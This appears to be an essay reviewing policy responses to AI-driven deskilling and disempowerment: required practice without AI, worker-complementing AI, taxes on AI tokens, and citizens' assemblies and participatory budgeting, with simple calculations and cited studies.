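**Required practice** is the most direct way to maintain skill. Unlike a cap on AI accuracy, it would let people use the best available help most of the time. In a simulation, working without AI one day in five preserved some ability, but nobody has tested such a quota in a real workplace. Evidence from pilots suggests that what people practise matters as much as how long they practise, since people who rehearse familiar problems may still fail at new ones.

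Having workers spend one day a week without AI would reduce output by a substantial but limited amount. Suppose AI triples what a worker can produce in a day. Over five days, a worker who always uses AI produces as much as 15 days of unaided work, while one who spends a day without it produces 13, or about 13% less. If AI multiplied output by ten, the loss would be 18%, and it could never exceed 20%. A whole industry might accept that if every firm followed the same rule, as airlines do with training. But the calculation assumes that the firm still needs the worker. If it could run the system without her, keeping her would cost it her whole salary.

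As a cheaper approach, Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend letting crews switch more often between long and short routes. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, and switching would let them practise as part of their normal work. Other employers could rotate people through jobs that use less AI, if such jobs still exist.

**AI that complements workers** would preserve their leverage as well as their skill, because employers would still need them. *Engineering the future* proposes that people stay closely involved in what AI does and make the important decisions themselves. Developers of systems that act on their own would have to state how likely those systems are to fail and justify the figure, as engineers do for other dangerous technology. The proposal depends on governments first agreeing not to build AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at the same time, which would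 require countries to overcome the same competition the proposal is meant to protect people from.

*AI*, an essay from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, argues that governments shouldn't try to steer AI this way because they can't predict which technologies will replace workers and which will eventually create jobs. Even the inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it several years later. Large AI companies also know more than their regulators, so they might shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

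The essay favours helping displaced workers and cites telephone operators as a precedent. Many of the women who lost their jobs to mechanical switches were still out of work or earning less years later, but younger women found other work without a lasting loss of pay. This supports helping those displaced, but the recovery depended on other employers needing workers. If AI could also do the new jobs, financial support would protect people's incomes but not their leverage.

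**Taxes on AI use** could replace the tax revenue lost when people no longer earn wages. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually bill their customers. At 10%, a $100 bill would produce $10 in tax. The tax would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

The tax would cover only final consumption, so AI that one business sells to another would be exempt. This avoids discouraging investment, but an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would presumably pay no tax on it. Irwin and colleagues suggest elsewhere that the tax could raise costs for companies that replace workers, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. Even without the exemption, the tax might not save many jobs. If AI did the work of a $60,000 employee for $20,000, a 10% tax would raise the cost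 to only $22,000. The tax would have to be 200% to make the AI as expensive as the employee.

The tax would also be difficult to collect. Companies could report fewer tokens than they sold, and Irwin and colleagues say that auditors can't yet reliably check the count from outside. Businesses could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers. The United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services, though Irwin and colleagues hope that a group of countries could resist such pressure together. It is still unknown who would bear the cost of the tax and how much useful activity it would discourage, and they call for economic modelling of both.

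A tax on AI might pay for schools or retraining, which could preserve skill. But the tax alone would put governments in much the same position as rentier states, so citizens would need other ways to influence how the money was spent.

**Stronger democratic participation** is meant to provide that influence. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that some important decisions should always require human deliberation, even when AI could make them better and faster. He regards the ability to deliberate as a public good that people lose if they don't use it. He would also protect the budgets of institutions that deal with long-term problems, so governments couldn't spend the money on the latest crisis.

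Sahoo supports this with a simulation in which people's capacity to govern falls past a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Conventional safeguards, such as procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay that point to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These timings follow from his assumptions about how fast capacity declines, and he doesn't test them against real institutions. The simulation is a reason to check whether safeguards only slow a decline, but it isn't a forecast.

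Better evidence comes from attempts to involve people in decisions unrelated to AI. In 2018, Irish voters legalised abortion in a referendum after an assembly of randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the law. In France, a similar assembly spent months on climate policy, but the government weakened or rejected many of its proposals. Both groups studied the issues and deliberated seriously, so the different outcomes were due in large part to what politicians did afterwards.

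In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how their city spends part of its money. Sónia Gonçalves studied Brazilian municipalities between 1990 and 2004 in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014). Municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation, and fewer infants died. Cities chose whether to adopt it, so other policies of the same local governments may explain part of the result. Still, this is some of the best evidence that taking part can change what a government does. Residents had an effect without expert knowledge, but they needed a government willing to share power. Porto Alegre, the city that made participatory budgeting famous, suspended it in 2017 under a new mayor.
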